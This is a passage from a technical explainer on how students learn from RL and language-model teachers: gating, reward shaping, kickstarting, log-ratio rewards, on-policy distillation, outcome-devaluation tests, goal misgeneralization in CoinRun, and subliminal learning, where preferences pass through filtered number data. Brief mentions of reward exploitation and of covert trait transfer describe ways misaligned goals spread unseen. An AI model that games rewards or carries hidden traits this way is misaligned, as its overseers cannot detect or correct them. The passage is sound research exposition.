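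They tested this with the teachers they had damaged in a quarter of states. Students that only copied these teachers ended at about 2 to 4 points. Students that also learned from the game's rewards reached about 6.5, and those with gating reached about 7, the score of an undamaged teacher. The gate can't produce this improvement alone, because it only stops the student from copying, and the student has to learn what to do instead from the rewards.

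The result also depended on good value estimates. Czarnecki and colleagues measured the teacher's values after the damage by having it play 100 games. A critic trained before the damage would have overestimated those values and kept the gate open too long. The gate also compares the values of whole states instead of single actions. If a teacher makes a mistake at the fork but plays well afterwards, it may still have the higher value, and the student then copies the mistake.

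Centa and Preux, in *Soft Action Priors*, replaced the on-off gate with a weight between 0 and 1 that the student learns for each state. In the same kind of grid worlds, they swapped some of the teacher's choices for deliberately bad ones, either at random or always in the same states. The learned weights matched existing methods when the teacher was left intact and outperformed them increasingly as the teacher was damaged more.

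Czarnecki and colleagues also used the teacher's values for bootstrapping, in which an agent judges an action by the immediate reward plus an estimate of what will follow:

r + γV_T(s′)

An actor-critic student would normally use its own estimate for the second part. At the fork, a teacher that values the passage at 10 gives "left" a score of 9, so the student prefers going left to taking the silver. If the teacher's values were zero everywhere, only immediate rewards would count, and the student would take the silver. Czarnecki and colleagues tried such a teacher and got very poor results.

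They proved that, with exact values, the bootstrapped student does at least as well as the teacher. It may not do much better, though. If the teacher never picks up the gold in the passage, it values the passage at 0. The student may learn from the reward to pick up the gold whenever it happens to be in the passage, but at the fork it will still avoid the passage, because its preferences about later outcomes depend on how the teacher would have played.

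### Rewarding progress

The teacher's values can also tell the student whether a step has improved its position. Czarnecki and colleagues added the change in the teacher's state value to the true reward. With a discount, the new reward is

r′ = r + γV_T(s′) − V_T(s)

This is potential shaping with the teacher's value as the potential. Over a whole game, the values of all later states cancel, which leaves only that of the starting state s₀:

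Σₜ γᵗ r′ₜ = Σₜ γᵗ rₜ − V_T(s₀)

The student can't affect this value, so all plans keep the same ranking. The table shows this for the safe-or-detour game with two teachers. The good teacher values the start at 1.8 and the far room at 2, while the poor teacher values them at 1 and 0.

| | True reward | Shaped by the good teacher | Shaped by the poor teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | −0.8 | 0 |
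| Detour | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Collect | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Skip | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| Total for "safe" | 1 | −0.8 | 0 |
| Total for the detour, then collecting | 1.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Total for the detour, then skipping | 0 | −1.8 | −1 |

With the good teacher, the shaped rewards equal the teacher's advantages, so the student gets a penalty as soon as it makes a mistake. With the poor teacher, the student gets a penalty for starting on the right path and has to discover the reward for collecting on its own. With either teacher, the best plan is still to take the detour and then collect, by the same margin of 0.8.

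The student's preferences therefore come from the reward it still receives. If the student's reward for collecting were only 0.5, "safe" would become the better plan even with the good teacher's values, which date from when the reward was 2. Centa and Preux instead use a bonus for actions to which the teacher gives a high probability. This bonus depends on the action as well as the states, so it doesn't cancel and can change which plan is best.

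Czarnecki and colleagues compared shaping with copying in a corridor where the student starts in the middle, with a reward of 1 at the right end and −1 at the left. When the teacher always went right, copying reached the best score very quickly. Shaping was faster than learning without a teacher but much slower than copying, possibly because, at the discount of 0.99 they used, a step left earns only about 0.02 less than a step right.

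Czarnecki and colleagues tested an adversarial teacher that always goes left, but gave it the good teacher's value function. Every method that copied the policy failed, while the shaped student still learned to go right. The experiment shows that shaping ignores a teacher's bad choices, but it doesn't test how well shaping copes with bad values. In theory, bad values can't change the best policy, but they expect bad values to slow training significantly.

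### Letting the teacher's influence fade

A simpler approach is to train the student on the teacher's outputs and the game's rewards together, and gradually reduce the weight of the teacher. Schmitt, Hudson and colleagues (2018), in *Kickstarting Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used the loss

L_RL − λₖ Σₐ π_T(a|s) ln π_S(a|s)

on states from the student's play, where L_RL is the ordinary actor-critic loss and λₖ is the weight of imitation at update k. The student copies only the teacher's policy and learns its own values from reward. In the main experiment, a small network taught a larger one to play 30 three-dimensional games, which include mazes and laser tag. The table gives average scores after 10 billion frames, on a scale where a human scores 100.

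| Training | Score |
|---|---|
| Small teacher | 39.7 |
| Large network, reward only | 51.9 |
| Student, imitation weight always 1 | 41.2 |
| Student, imitation weight always 2 | 40.8 |
| Student, weight falling from 1 to 0 over 2 billion frames | 60.8 |
| Student, weight falling from 2 to 0 over 4 billion frames | 50.3 |
| Student, weight adjusted automatically | 56.9 |

With a constant weight, the student's score stayed close to its teacher's, well below what the same network achieved from reward alone. With a weight that fell to zero quickly enough, the student outscored both the teacher and the network trained from reward alone. An automatically adjusted weight was almost negligible after 2 billion frames.

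The fork shows how a constant weight mixes two sets of preferences. Suppose that the teacher's soft target is 72.5% for gold, 26.7% for silver and 0.8% for bronze, but that the student's own reward makes silver worth 9 and gold 8. *Preference-Based Self-Distillation* (2026) shows that if imitation takes the form of a reverse KL penalty, the best compromise is the teacher's distribution tilted towards higher rewards. With a penalty of weight λ and a single choice to make, the student's probabilities are proportional to

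π_T(a) exp(Q(a)/λ)

At λ = 10, the student takes the gold 71% of the time, much like its teacher. At λ = 1, the teacher's one-point preference for gold cancels silver's one-point higher reward, so the student takes each half the time. At λ = 0.1, it takes the silver more than 99.9% of the time. Kickstarting uses KL divergence in the other direction, so the exact numbers would differ, but its constant weights also tie the student to the teacher's policy.

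Once the weight reaches zero, only the reward determines what counts as success, but the teacher may still have affected which strategies the student found. In one game, the agent must repeatedly find the same goal in a maze from different starting points. A network trained on all 30 games from reward alone never learned to remember the maze, but a student with a specialist teacher for each game did, even though it copied only the teachers' actions. The specialists also raised the average score over all the games to 73.8. The specialist for one laser-tag game had learned nothing, and the automatic adjustment soon reduced its weight to zero.

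Adding rewards doesn't guarantee that a student will improve. Sabbaghi and colleagues constructed a two-state counterexample. They point out that a reward term leaves the imitation term unchanged, so the student still learns every teacher action, helpful or not. Gating and advantage weights address this problem.

### Copying the policy and the values together

In *Transient Non-Stationarity and Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Igl, Farquhar and colleagues, 2020), the student copies both outputs of an actor-critic teacher and learns from reward at the same time. Its loss is

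α_π KL(π_T ‖ π_S) + α_V (V_T − V_S)² + L_PG + λ_TD L_TD

The last two terms train the student's policy and values on the game's rewards. The weight α_π starts at 1 and α_V starts at 0.5, and both fall to zero during each round of distillation. The student then replaces the teacher, continues to learn, and later teaches a new, randomly initialized network.

In reinforcement learning, an agent's training data change as it improves. Igl and colleagues found evidence that a network trained on changing data generalises worse, even if it ends up performing just as well on the training data. To avoid this, they trained a new network to match the trained agent's outputs without going through the earlier stages. This raised the average score on unseen levels in six Procgen games. In one of them, Climber, it did so without improving the score on training levels. Leaving the reward terms out of the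 new network's training made the results worse.

In principle, a teacher's policy and state values together determine its reward. But these experiments can't show whether the student's preferences came from the teacher's policy and values, because student and teacher played the same game for the same rewards. Most other experiments that combined a teacher with rewards have the same limitation. The corridor with the adversarial teacher is an exception, since the teacher sought the outcome that the student's reward penalised. Experimenters could test kickstarting in the same way by training a teacher to prefer gold, giving its student a reward that favours silver, and recording which coin the student takes before and after the imitation weight reaches zero.

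## What do a language model's token probabilities reveal about the reward it was trained on?

Developers usually apply reinforcement learning to a language model only after it has learned to imitate a large amount of text. Its probabilities initially reflect what people tend to write, and the reward then shifts them. Many developers limit this shift by subtracting from the reward a penalty for departing from a fixed *reference model*, usually the same model before reinforcement learning. A student that copies the resulting teacher receives soft action targets, one probability for each possible next token. These targets reflect both the reward and the reference model's probabilities.

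### The reward as a ratio of two models

Let x be a prompt, y a complete answer and r(x,y) its reward. The teacher's policy π maximises the average, over its own answers, of

r(x,y) − β ln(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))

where β is the strength of the penalty. The average of the logarithm is the KL divergence from the reference. To find the best policy, define

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities of all answers add up to 1. Solving this definition for r and substituting the result turns the objective into

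β ln Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term doesn't depend on the teacher, and the second is zero only if π equals π*, so π* is the optimal policy. The reward is therefore

r(x,y) = β ln(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β ln Z(x)

This is Schulman and colleagues' equation for the soft advantage, with the whole answer treated as a single action and β ln Z(x) as the state value. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) used it to build DPO, a training method that fits the log-ratio directly to people's choices between two answers.

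Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, a long one with a reward of 1 and a short one with a reward of 2, and the reference model gives the long one a much higher probability.

| | Long answer | Short answer |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | 1 | 2 |
| Reference model | 90% | 10% |
| Teacher, β = 1 | 76.8% | 23.2% |
| β × log-ratio | −0.16 | 0.84 |
| Teacher, β = 0.1 | 0.04% | 99.96% |
| β × log-ratio | −0.77 | 0.23 |

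For both teachers, the two log-ratios multiplied by β differ by exactly one point, which is the true gap in reward. Each scaled log-ratio differs from the answer's reward by β ln Z(x), which is the same for all answers to a prompt but varies between prompts, so log-ratios can't show whether the answers to one prompt are better than those to another. The long answer has a negative log-ratio despite its positive reward because the sign shows only whether the teacher gives the answer more or less often than the reference does.

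Training methods can avoid the constant by comparing answers to the same prompt, as DPO does. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does the equivalent for image generators. The method takes several images made from the same prompt, subtracts a group average from their rewards and the corresponding average from their log-ratios, and trains the model to make the two sets of differences match.

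### What a student copies from the teacher alone

At β = 1, the teacher gives the long answer 77% of the time, although the short one has the higher reward. Treating these probabilities as a softmax of the rewards at temperature 1 would wrongly imply that the long answer's reward is 1.2 points higher. That calculation is valid with an entropy bonus, where the reference is uniform, but a language model's reference is far from uniform.

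If the reference is unknown, the teacher's probabilities are compatible with any reward. For any reward r, a reference proportional to π_T exp(−r/β) would have produced the same teacher policy π_T. For example, a reference that gave each answer 50% and a reward that favoured the long answer by 1.2 points would also give the long answer 76.8% and the other 23.2%.

A student that matches the teacher perfectly therefore copies both the tendency to give long answers and the reward's partial correction of it, and its targets don't distinguish the two. The balance between them depends on β. At β = 0.1, the reward dominates and the teacher's probabilities rank the answers correctly, but the target is almost hard, with nearly all the probability on one answer.

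### Logits as Q-values

Students of language models normally train on one token at a time, with the text so far as the state. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, showed that an optimal teacher's logits, multiplied by β, then act as soft Q-values. The state value follows from them:

V(s) = β ln Σₐ exp(Q(s,a)/β)

These Q-values count β times the reference's log-probability as part of each token's reward, so the logits mix reward and habit just as the probabilities do. Dividing by the reference's probability removes the habit and leaves

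β ln(π*(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)) = r(s,a) + V(s′) − V(s)

This is the token's reward after potential shaping, with the teacher's state value as the potential. The log-ratio of a single token can therefore differ from its reward. Suppose that the reference begins an answer with "Yes" or "No" equally often. "No" ends the answer and earns 1 point. After "Yes", the reference continues with "certainly" 80% of the time, which earns nothing, and with "probably" 20% of the time, which earns 2 points. With β = 1, the optimal teacher has these log-ratios:

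| Token | Reward | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|
| "No" | 1 | 0.08 |
| "Yes" | 0 | −0.09 |
| "certainly", after "Yes" | 0 | −0.82 |
| "probably", after "Yes" | 2 | 1.18 |

The token "Yes" has a negative log-ratio even though it carries no penalty and begins the best answer. The teacher sometimes continues with "certainly", which makes the state after "Yes" worth slightly less than the starting state. Over complete answers, the log-ratios add up to 1.08 for "Yes, probably", 0.08 for "No" and −0.92 for "Yes, certainly". Each total is the true reward minus 0.92, so differences between totals equal differences in true reward, although a single token's log-ratio can be misleading.

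Rafailov and colleagues examined individual tokens in a 2.8-billion-parameter model trained with DPO to summarise Reddit posts. They took a correct summary of a post about a job offer and changed the salary from 38k to 250k and the position from entry level to management. The log-ratios changed mainly at the false words. The model had learned which words were at fault from training data that compared only whole summaries. This is an encouraging illustration, but the evidence is a few hand-picked examples.

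They also proved that every language model is optimal for some reward. An observer can therefore compute an implied reward even for a model that never had any reinforcement learning, so being able to compute one is no evidence that it resembles anything the model's developers rewarded.

*Generalist Reward Models* (2025) nevertheless extracts a reward from the logits of models trained only to predict text. It treats the logits as Q-values and subtracts the value of the next state from each. According to *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), the proof assumes that the writers of the training text behaved almost optimally. If rewards are not discounted, the state values cancel when the rewards are summed over a complete answer. This leaves the answer's log-probability plus a constant for the prompt, so the extracted reward ranks complete answers to a prompt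 by their probability. *Triviality Corrected Endogenous Reward* (2026) describes how using a model's log-probabilities as the reward favours trivial text. Its remedy compares a specialist model with a generalist one, which reintroduces a reference model.

### Distillation with the teacher's probabilities as reward

Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* (2025) treats copying a teacher as a form of reinforcement learning. The student writes an answer, the teacher computes the log-probability of each token in it, and the student updates as if the token's advantage were

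ln π_T(a|s) − ln π_S(a|s)

A token becomes more likely if the teacher gives it a higher probability than the student does. The average advantage is the negative of the reverse KL divergence. *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) shows that maximising this average is the same as maximising a reward of ln π_T(a|s) plus an entropy bonus of weight 1. The best policy for that combination is an exact copy of the teacher.

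This reward is dense, with one number per token, whereas reinforcement learning on maths problems typically gives one per answer. Thinking Machines Lab cites results for an 8-billion-parameter model on AIME 2024, a maths competition. Reinforcement learning raised its score from 55.0% to 67.6% in 17,920 GPU hours, while on-policy distillation raised it to 74.4% in 1,800 GPU hours.

The dense reward differs from the reward that trained the teacher. In the two-answer example, the dense reward is −0.26 for the long answer and −1.46 for the short one, even though the short answer has the higher true reward. Thinking Machines Lab calls reverse KL "unhackable" because a low divergence always corresponds to behaviour that is probable for the teacher. This rules out strange answers that score well by exploiting a flaw in a reward model, but a probable answer may still have a low true reward.

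One of its examples is a puzzle about ice cubes in a frying pan, which the student wrongly treated as pure arithmetic. The teacher gave low probabilities to the tokens that began the mistaken lines of reasoning, but not to the wrong final answer, which followed predictably from them. A reward for correct answers would have been assigned at the final answer. The pattern fits the soft Q-value formula, in which the log-ratio turns negative where the expected reward drops. It also fits a teacher that merely predicts how a text will continue, so the example can't show whether the probabilities represent soft Q-values or only text prediction.

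### Going beyond the teacher

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning beyond Teacher*, rewrote on-policy distillation with a reference model. The student maximises ln(π_T/π_ref) minus a KL penalty for departing from the reference. The two terms have equal weight, so the reference cancels, and any model can serve. If the reward instead has a weight of λ, the reference no longer cancels, and the best student satisfies

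ln π_S = λ ln π_T + (1 − λ) ln π_ref + constant

If the teacher is optimal, this has the same effect as dividing its β by λ. In the two-answer example, λ = 2 raises the probability of the short answer from 23% to 45%. The student then follows the reward more closely than its teacher does, even though it never receives the reward.

Yang and colleagues tested this on a 4-billion-parameter model. They trained one copy by reinforcement learning on maths and another on programming, with a reward of 1 for a correct solution and 0 otherwise, then distilled each back into the original model. The scores are averages over four maths and three programming benchmarks.

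| Model | Maths | Programming |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 15.4% | 52.4% |
| Teacher | 46.0% | 61.2% |
| Student, λ = 1 | 46.5% | 60.8% |
| Student, λ = 1.25 | 48.0% | 62.1% |

Another 100 steps of reinforcement learning took the maths teacher only to 46.9%, while the student with λ = 1.25 had trained for 50 steps. If the log-ratio were unrelated to the reward, exaggerating it would be unlikely to produce more correct answers. The gains are therefore evidence that the log-ratio tends to increase with the reward, though not that it is proportional to it. With λ = 1.5, training could become unstable and scores could fall. Yang and colleagues suspect that the student then exploits tokens whose log-ratios are too large. Answers also grew longer as λ rose, although the reward depended only on correctness.

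The choice of reference matters once λ differs from 1. With a 4-billion-parameter teacher and a 1.7-billion-parameter student, Yang and colleagues tried both the student's starting model and the teacher's model from before reinforcement learning as the reference. The teacher's earlier model worked better in both maths and programming, as the theory predicts. Only the ratio of the teacher's probabilities to those of its earlier model isolates what the reward changed. The ratio to the student's starting model also includes the differences between a larger and a smaller model.

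*Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested the same extrapolation on three other students. The extrapolation beat plain on-policy distillation by an average of 0.6, 0.2 and 2.2 percentage points over ten maths benchmarks, so the benefit seems real but is often small.

### Probabilities that carry no preference

Wang and colleagues' own method uses the reward to determine whether an answer was good, and the teacher to divide the credit among its tokens. In answers that score above average, each token's weight is the ratio of the teacher's probability to the student's, clipped and then rescaled so that the geometric mean of the weights in the answer is 1. In the remaining answers, every token has a weight of 1, because otherwise the largest penalties would go to the tokens whose probability is highest under the teacher relative to the student.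 With a student of 4 billion parameters, the method averaged 59.0% on the maths benchmarks, compared with 57.4% for reinforcement learning alone and 56.0% for on-policy distillation. Using the teacher's weights for below-average answers as well lowered the score to 50.2%.

One experiment tested whether a student also picks up information that the reward lacks. The teacher was the student itself with only the temperature changed, to 0.8 when the student's entropy was above 0.5 and to 1.2 otherwise. The student's entropy moved towards 0.5 with both the paper's method and on-policy distillation, but not with reinforcement learning alone.

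This teacher and its student ranked the tokens in each state identically, so the student learned how widely to spread its probability but not a new ranking. A student trained to match a teacher's probabilities learns the teacher's sampling setting as readily as its preferences.

### The teacher's state values as a signal

Kwon, Ko and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Distillation via Value based Reinforcement Learning*, gave the student the teacher's state values instead of its probabilities. The teacher was a DPO-trained, 8-billion-parameter Llama model. They computed V(s) from its logits with the formula above and added a multiple of V(s′) − V(s) to the reward in the DPO training of a 1-billion-parameter student. On MT-Bench, where another language model grades the answers, the student scored 3.97, compared with 3.70 for DPO alone and 5.74 for the teacher. When they added the teacher's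 log-probabilities instead of the value term, the student scored 3.43.

They attribute the difference to potential shaping, which leaves the best policy unchanged, whereas log-probabilities can conflict with the human preferences in the data. But this doesn't account for the gain. Over a complete answer, the changes in value add up to the value after the last token minus the value of the prompt. DPO compares two answers to the same prompt, so the prompt's value cancels, and the teacher contributes only the difference between its final values for the two answers. The theorem on potential shaping requires those final values to be zero, in which case the teacher would have no effect.

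The gain must therefore come from the level of the teacher's logits after the last token, which the softmax leaves undetermined. That level may still be a useful signal, since a network's logits can carry information that its training didn't require. But direct evidence that it represents preferences is weak. The summed changes in value were higher for the preferred answer in only 25.8% of pairs, compared with 19.6% for log-probabilities and the 50% expected from random guessing.

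### How well the log-ratio ranks answers

A log-ratio can also be a poor reward for new answers even if it fits the training data. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared log-ratios with explicit reward models, which compute a score from the network's hidden activity. Both kinds started from the same six language models of 1 to 8 billion parameters and were trained on the same comparisons between answers. The explicit models were usually more accurate when the test answers were paraphrases or translations. On maths and programming questions, which were new subjects for both, the log-ratios did as well or better.

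Razin and colleagues trace the difference to how the two kinds of reward model learn. Raising an answer's log-ratio means raising the probability of its particular tokens, which may leave the probability of a paraphrase unchanged or even lower it. The log-ratio can therefore give different rewards to two answers that differ only in wording.

In another experiment, they trained a 1-billion-parameter model to tell whether a route through a network visits every point exactly once and returns to the start. Its log-ratios were higher for the correct route in 99.3% of new pairs, yet the model never produced a correct route when asked to write one. Both results are possible because a ratio can be large while both probabilities are tiny. If training raises an answer's probability from one in a trillion to one in ten billion, its log-ratio is 4.6, but the model will almost never give that answer.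 A student trained on the model's own answers would have learned nothing about this difference in log-ratios.

### When the formula gives the wrong reward

The formula assumes that the teacher has reached the optimum. If training in the two-answer example stops when the short answer has risen from 10% to only 15%, the log-ratios with β = 1 imply a reward gap of 0.46 points instead of 1. At the start of training, they imply no gap, whatever the reward.

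If the developers used no reference penalty, there is no β to multiply the log-ratios by, and the log-probabilities never converge, as with other policy-gradient teachers that have no entropy bonus. Once the short answer reaches 99% probability, the log-ratios differ by 6.8. That difference may still show which answer earned more reward, but not how much more.

Many distillation methods also use only part of the teacher's distribution. *Why On-Policy Distillation Sometimes Fails* (2026) keeps only 16 tokens in each state. *Distilling the Shape of Uncertainty* (2026) describes a common version that keeps the student's most probable tokens and rescales their probabilities to add up to 1. Rescaling shifts the log-probability of every kept token by the same amount, so it preserves the differences between kept tokens, but the differences between kept and dropped tokens are lost.

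A list of the teacher's most probable tokens would be a particularly poor guide to what the reward penalised. If reinforcement learning cut a token's probability from 5% to 0.001%, its log-ratio of −8.5 would be strong evidence of a penalty, but the token would no longer be on the list.

*On-policy Distillation with Verifiable Reward* (2026) reports that the most widely used variant of on-policy distillation scores only the token the student chose. This gives the right KL divergence on average, but a token with a probability of one in a million would be scored about once in a million visits to the same preceding text, and few texts recur that often. The teacher has the same problem, since its log-ratios for tokens it never sampled in training are side effects of updates made on other samples.

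A probability of zero makes the log-ratio undefined or infinite, so *An RL View of OPD* (2026) assumes that the teacher and the reference both give some probability to every token the student might produce. In practice, near-zero student probabilities are also a problem. Thinking Machines Lab notes that a student that doesn't know a subject may at first have almost no chance of producing the relevant tokens, and the teacher can't score tokens that never appear. The lab therefore generally starts from models already trained on text about the subject.

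## Does the student pursue the teacher's outcomes or only repeat its choices?

A student that goes left at the fork may be pursuing the gold or only repeating a response to forks. Its choices look the same in both cases until something about the gold changes. Psychologists face the same problem with trained animals, and their standard solution, outcome devaluation, also works for networks.

### Changing an outcome after training

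In 1981, Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson trained rats to press a lever for food pellets. They then took the lever away and made some rats averse to the pellets by pairing the food with an injection that causes nausea. When they brought the lever back, it no longer delivered food, and the averse rats pressed it less than the others. Because pressing produced nothing in this last stage, the rats could not have learned then that it led to something unpleasant. They must have combined what they knew about the lever with what they had since learned about the pellets. Adams reported a year later that rats with much longer training kept pressing despite the aversion, behavior that psychologists call a habit.

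An experimenter could place the agent in the passage and let it take the gold several times for 0 points with training switched on, then return it to the fork with training switched off. Going left is now worth 0 points, so an agent that chooses by outcome goes straight ahead to the silver.

Two tests need no training. One swaps the coins in full view. The other puts a wall at the far end of the passage, so that the agent can still choose "left" but no longer reaches the gold by doing so. These tests are easier to run but also easier to pass, because an agent trained on many layouts may have learned a separate response to each, including "go ahead when there is a wall".

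### Why a faithful copy can fail

A DQN stores the result of past experience as a single number for each action, without the outcomes that produced it. If its estimates for different states were independent, devaluing the gold in the passage would lower the estimate there to 0 but leave the estimate for "left" at 9, so the DQN would still go left. It would need another update at the fork, with a target of 0 + 0.9 × 0 = 0, before it stopped doing so. In a real network, all estimates share the same weights, so training in the passage could also shift the estimate at the fork, but by an unpredictable amount.

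A planning agent stores the map and the rewards separately and recalculates when either changes. Nathaniel Daw, Yael Niv and Peter Dayan proposed in 2005 that animals use both planning and stored values, and that long training shifts control towards stored values. This would explain why Adams's heavily trained rats kept pressing.

A student of a DQN can fail a devaluation test because it accurately copies a teacher that would also fail, so researchers need to test the teacher as well.

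| Teacher | Student | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Adjusts | Adjusts | The student learned how the choice depends on the outcome |
| Adjusts | Does not adjust | The student learned the choice without that dependence |
| Does not adjust | Does not adjust | The student copied a habit |
| Does not adjust | Adjusts | The student generalised differently from its teacher |

The kind of target matters more for how quickly the student can relearn. A student that has copied the Q-values exactly outputs 9, 8 and 4.5 at the fork and 10 in the passage, so it can continue with ordinary Q-learning. A student trained on soft targets at a temperature of 1 could match them just as well with outputs of 1, 0 and −3.5 at the fork and 0 in the passage, where there is only one way forward. If it then began Q-learning at the fork, with the coins at their original values, its target for "left" would be 0.9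 × 0 = 0 and its target for "ahead" would be 8. It would stop going for the gold until it had learned the value of the passage.

A student trained to predict state values can adjust to some changes without retraining if it also has access to the rules. If a new rule made a chess move lead to a different position, the student that Ruoss and colleagues trained on position values would rate that position instead. But its ratings would still be based on the old rules for the rest of the game.

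The students on Atari, Procgen and Four Rooms faced new positions, levels and layouts, but the same outcomes earned rewards as before. A high score shows that a student can still reach those outcomes. It could do so by pursuing them or by using a learned response that works in similar states.

### Goals that coincide in training

Even a test that moves the reward needs careful interpretation, because the teacher may have learned a different goal from the one its developers intended. Lauro Langosco and colleagues showed this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) with CoinRun, a game in which the agent runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the experimenters put it elsewhere, the agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully but usually ran past the coin to the end of the level. Placing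 the coin at random in a few per cent of the training levels made this failure much rarer.

Suppose a student copies such a teacher on the original levels, where the coin is always at the end of the level. A teacher that values the coin and one that values the end could produce the same actions, probabilities and Q-values there, so no target from those levels can distinguish the two goals. The goal the student learns depends on its own network and could differ from the teacher's.

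Richer targets can help if the two goals differ slightly. Suppose a corridor has a coin one square before the wall at its right-hand end, and the agent is three steps from the coin and four from the wall. One teacher's values depend on the distance to the coin and the other's on the distance to the wall. Each teacher gets 10 points for arriving, with a discount factor of 0.9.

| | Values follow the coin | Values follow the wall |
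|---|---|---|
| Hard action target | Right | Right |
| Soft action target for "right", temperature 1 | 82.3% | 80.0% |
| Q-value of "right" | 8.10 | 7.29 |
| Q-value of "left" | 6.56 | 5.90 |

The hard target is the same for both teachers. The Q-values differ by about 10%, because the wall is one step further away. The soft targets differ by only 2.3 percentage points, and at the temperature of 0.01 that worked best on Atari, both would be nearly 100%. A student that learned the wrong goal would have a squared error of about 1.1 in this state, but a KL divergence of only about 0.002. Q-value targets could therefore help a student learn the right goal from states where the best action is the same for both goals. But the example assumes precise estimates, and a DQN's errors can easily exceed 10%. Collecting more varied states, including some with the coin far from the wall, would be more reliable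 and would make even hard targets informative.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In the cases so far, a preference could reach the student only if the targets showed it in some state. Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues reported an exception in *Nature* in 2026. They instructed a language model to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. After removing answers visibly connected to the trait, they trained a second copy of the same model on the rest. The student then named the owl as its favourite animal much more often. They called this *subliminal learning* and found that it largely depended on the teacher and student starting from the same model.

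In *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with cats on a 7-billion-parameter model. The original model chose the cat in 3.1% of its answers, and a student trained on numbers from an unbiased teacher chose it in 2.9%. A student trained on numbers from a teacher biased toward cats chose it in 91.1%.

### The one-step theorem

Cloud and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, a small training step on any of the teacher's outputs can't move the student away from the teacher. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, give a short version of the argument. Let the teacher and student start from the same weights θ₀, and let training on the trait move the teacher's weights by Δ. Let J be the matrix that gives the effect of a small change in each weight on the outputs that the student will copy. To a first approximation, the teacher's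 outputs change by

JΔ

The student tries to close this gap. With squared error, its first gradient step is proportional to

δ = JᵀJΔ

To see whether this step goes in the teacher's direction, multiply it by Δ:

Δ·δ = ΔᵀJᵀJΔ = ‖JΔ‖²

A squared length is never negative, so the student's step either goes partly in the teacher's direction or, if the trait didn't affect the copied outputs, doesn't move along that direction. If the teacher acquired the trait through one small gradient step on some loss, Δ points in the direction that reduces this loss. To a first approximation, the student's step then also reduces the loss or leaves it unchanged, even though the student was never trained on that loss or the data behind it.

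Suppose a teacher and a student each have two weights, w₁ and w₂, that start at 0. Each has a visible output, w₁ + w₂, and a hidden output, w₁. Training the teacher's hidden output to 1 raises w₁ to 1, which also raises its visible output to 1. The student then learns to copy only the visible output. Both weights affect that output equally, so gradient descent raises each to 0.5. The student's hidden output is therefore 0.5, half the teacher's, even though the student was never trained on it.

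Different starting weights can break this connection. If another network's hidden output were −w₁, the same training on the visible output would lower the hidden output to −0.5.

The theorem covers only a small step near the shared starting point. After many steps, J has changed, and the student's later updates could in principle lead elsewhere. Zhang and Chen found that transfer in small networks increased as the teacher moved further from its starting weights, then declined once the teacher was too far away for the approximation to hold.

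### Learning digits from noise

Cloud and colleagues also demonstrated the effect in a small image classifier. Kitkana and Arora repeated this experiment 100 times in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026). Their network has ten outputs for the digits 0 to 9 and three auxiliary outputs with no assigned meaning, and all 13 share the same hidden layers.

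The teacher and student begin as identical random networks. The teacher trains on labelled digits, with a loss that uses only its ten digit outputs. Its three auxiliary outputs change too, because the hidden layers beneath them change. The student then trains on images of random noise to match only the teacher's auxiliary outputs. In the test, it classifies real digits with its own ten untrained digit outputs.

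The students classified 55.3% of the digits correctly on average, with individual runs ranging from 26% to 76%. Guessing would give about 10%. In 78% of training steps, the update that improved the match on noise also pointed towards better digit recognition. The alignment was very weak, with an average cosine of 0.0075, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. To test whether this alignment mattered, Kitkana and Arora removed the component of each update that improved digit recognition. The student matched the auxiliary outputs just as well as before, but its accuracy fell to 10.1%. A small bias in the same direction over many steps therefore accounts for nearly all of the learning in this experiment.

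Li and colleagues tested how starting weights affect distillation in a similar network. The student reached 75.2% accuracy when it started from the same weights as the teacher and 9.5% when it did not. Training only the student's hidden layers gave 73.1%, while training only its auxiliary output layer gave 8.4%, the same as no distillation.

The result for different starting weights can be explained by the student's digit outputs, which still have their initial random weights. A teacher that started from the same weights has adapted its hidden layers to digit outputs that began with those weights, so the student's digit outputs can make some use of the hidden layers it learns. When the teacher started from different weights, the student's hidden layers don't match its digit outputs, but the student could still have learned useful features that these untrained outputs can't use.

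### How general is the effect?

Researchers have reproduced subliminal learning in several open models, but its strength varies widely. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) confirmed the results for animals and added actors and politicians. In Qwen, a student trained on numbers from a teacher with a preference for Trump mentioned him in about 78% of its answers, compared with 0.06% for a control student. But some animals became less popular with students trained on numbers from teachers that preferred those animals. Chess moves transmitted preferences more weakly than numbers did, and a third model, Ministral, showed almost no effect with either.

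Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, offer an explanation for language models. A steering vector is a fixed set of numbers that an experimenter adds to a model's internal activity to change its behaviour. The researchers computed one by averaging the changes in the teacher's activity when it was instructed to love an animal. When they removed this vector from the teacher while it wrote the number sequences, the preference hardly passed to the student. Students of ordinary biased teachers developed a similar shift in their own activity. When adding the vector to the original model didn't produce a preference, as with raccoons and frogs, students didn't acquire one either. The explanation also accounts for weak transfer between different models, because the vector's effect on the number sequences depends on the model.

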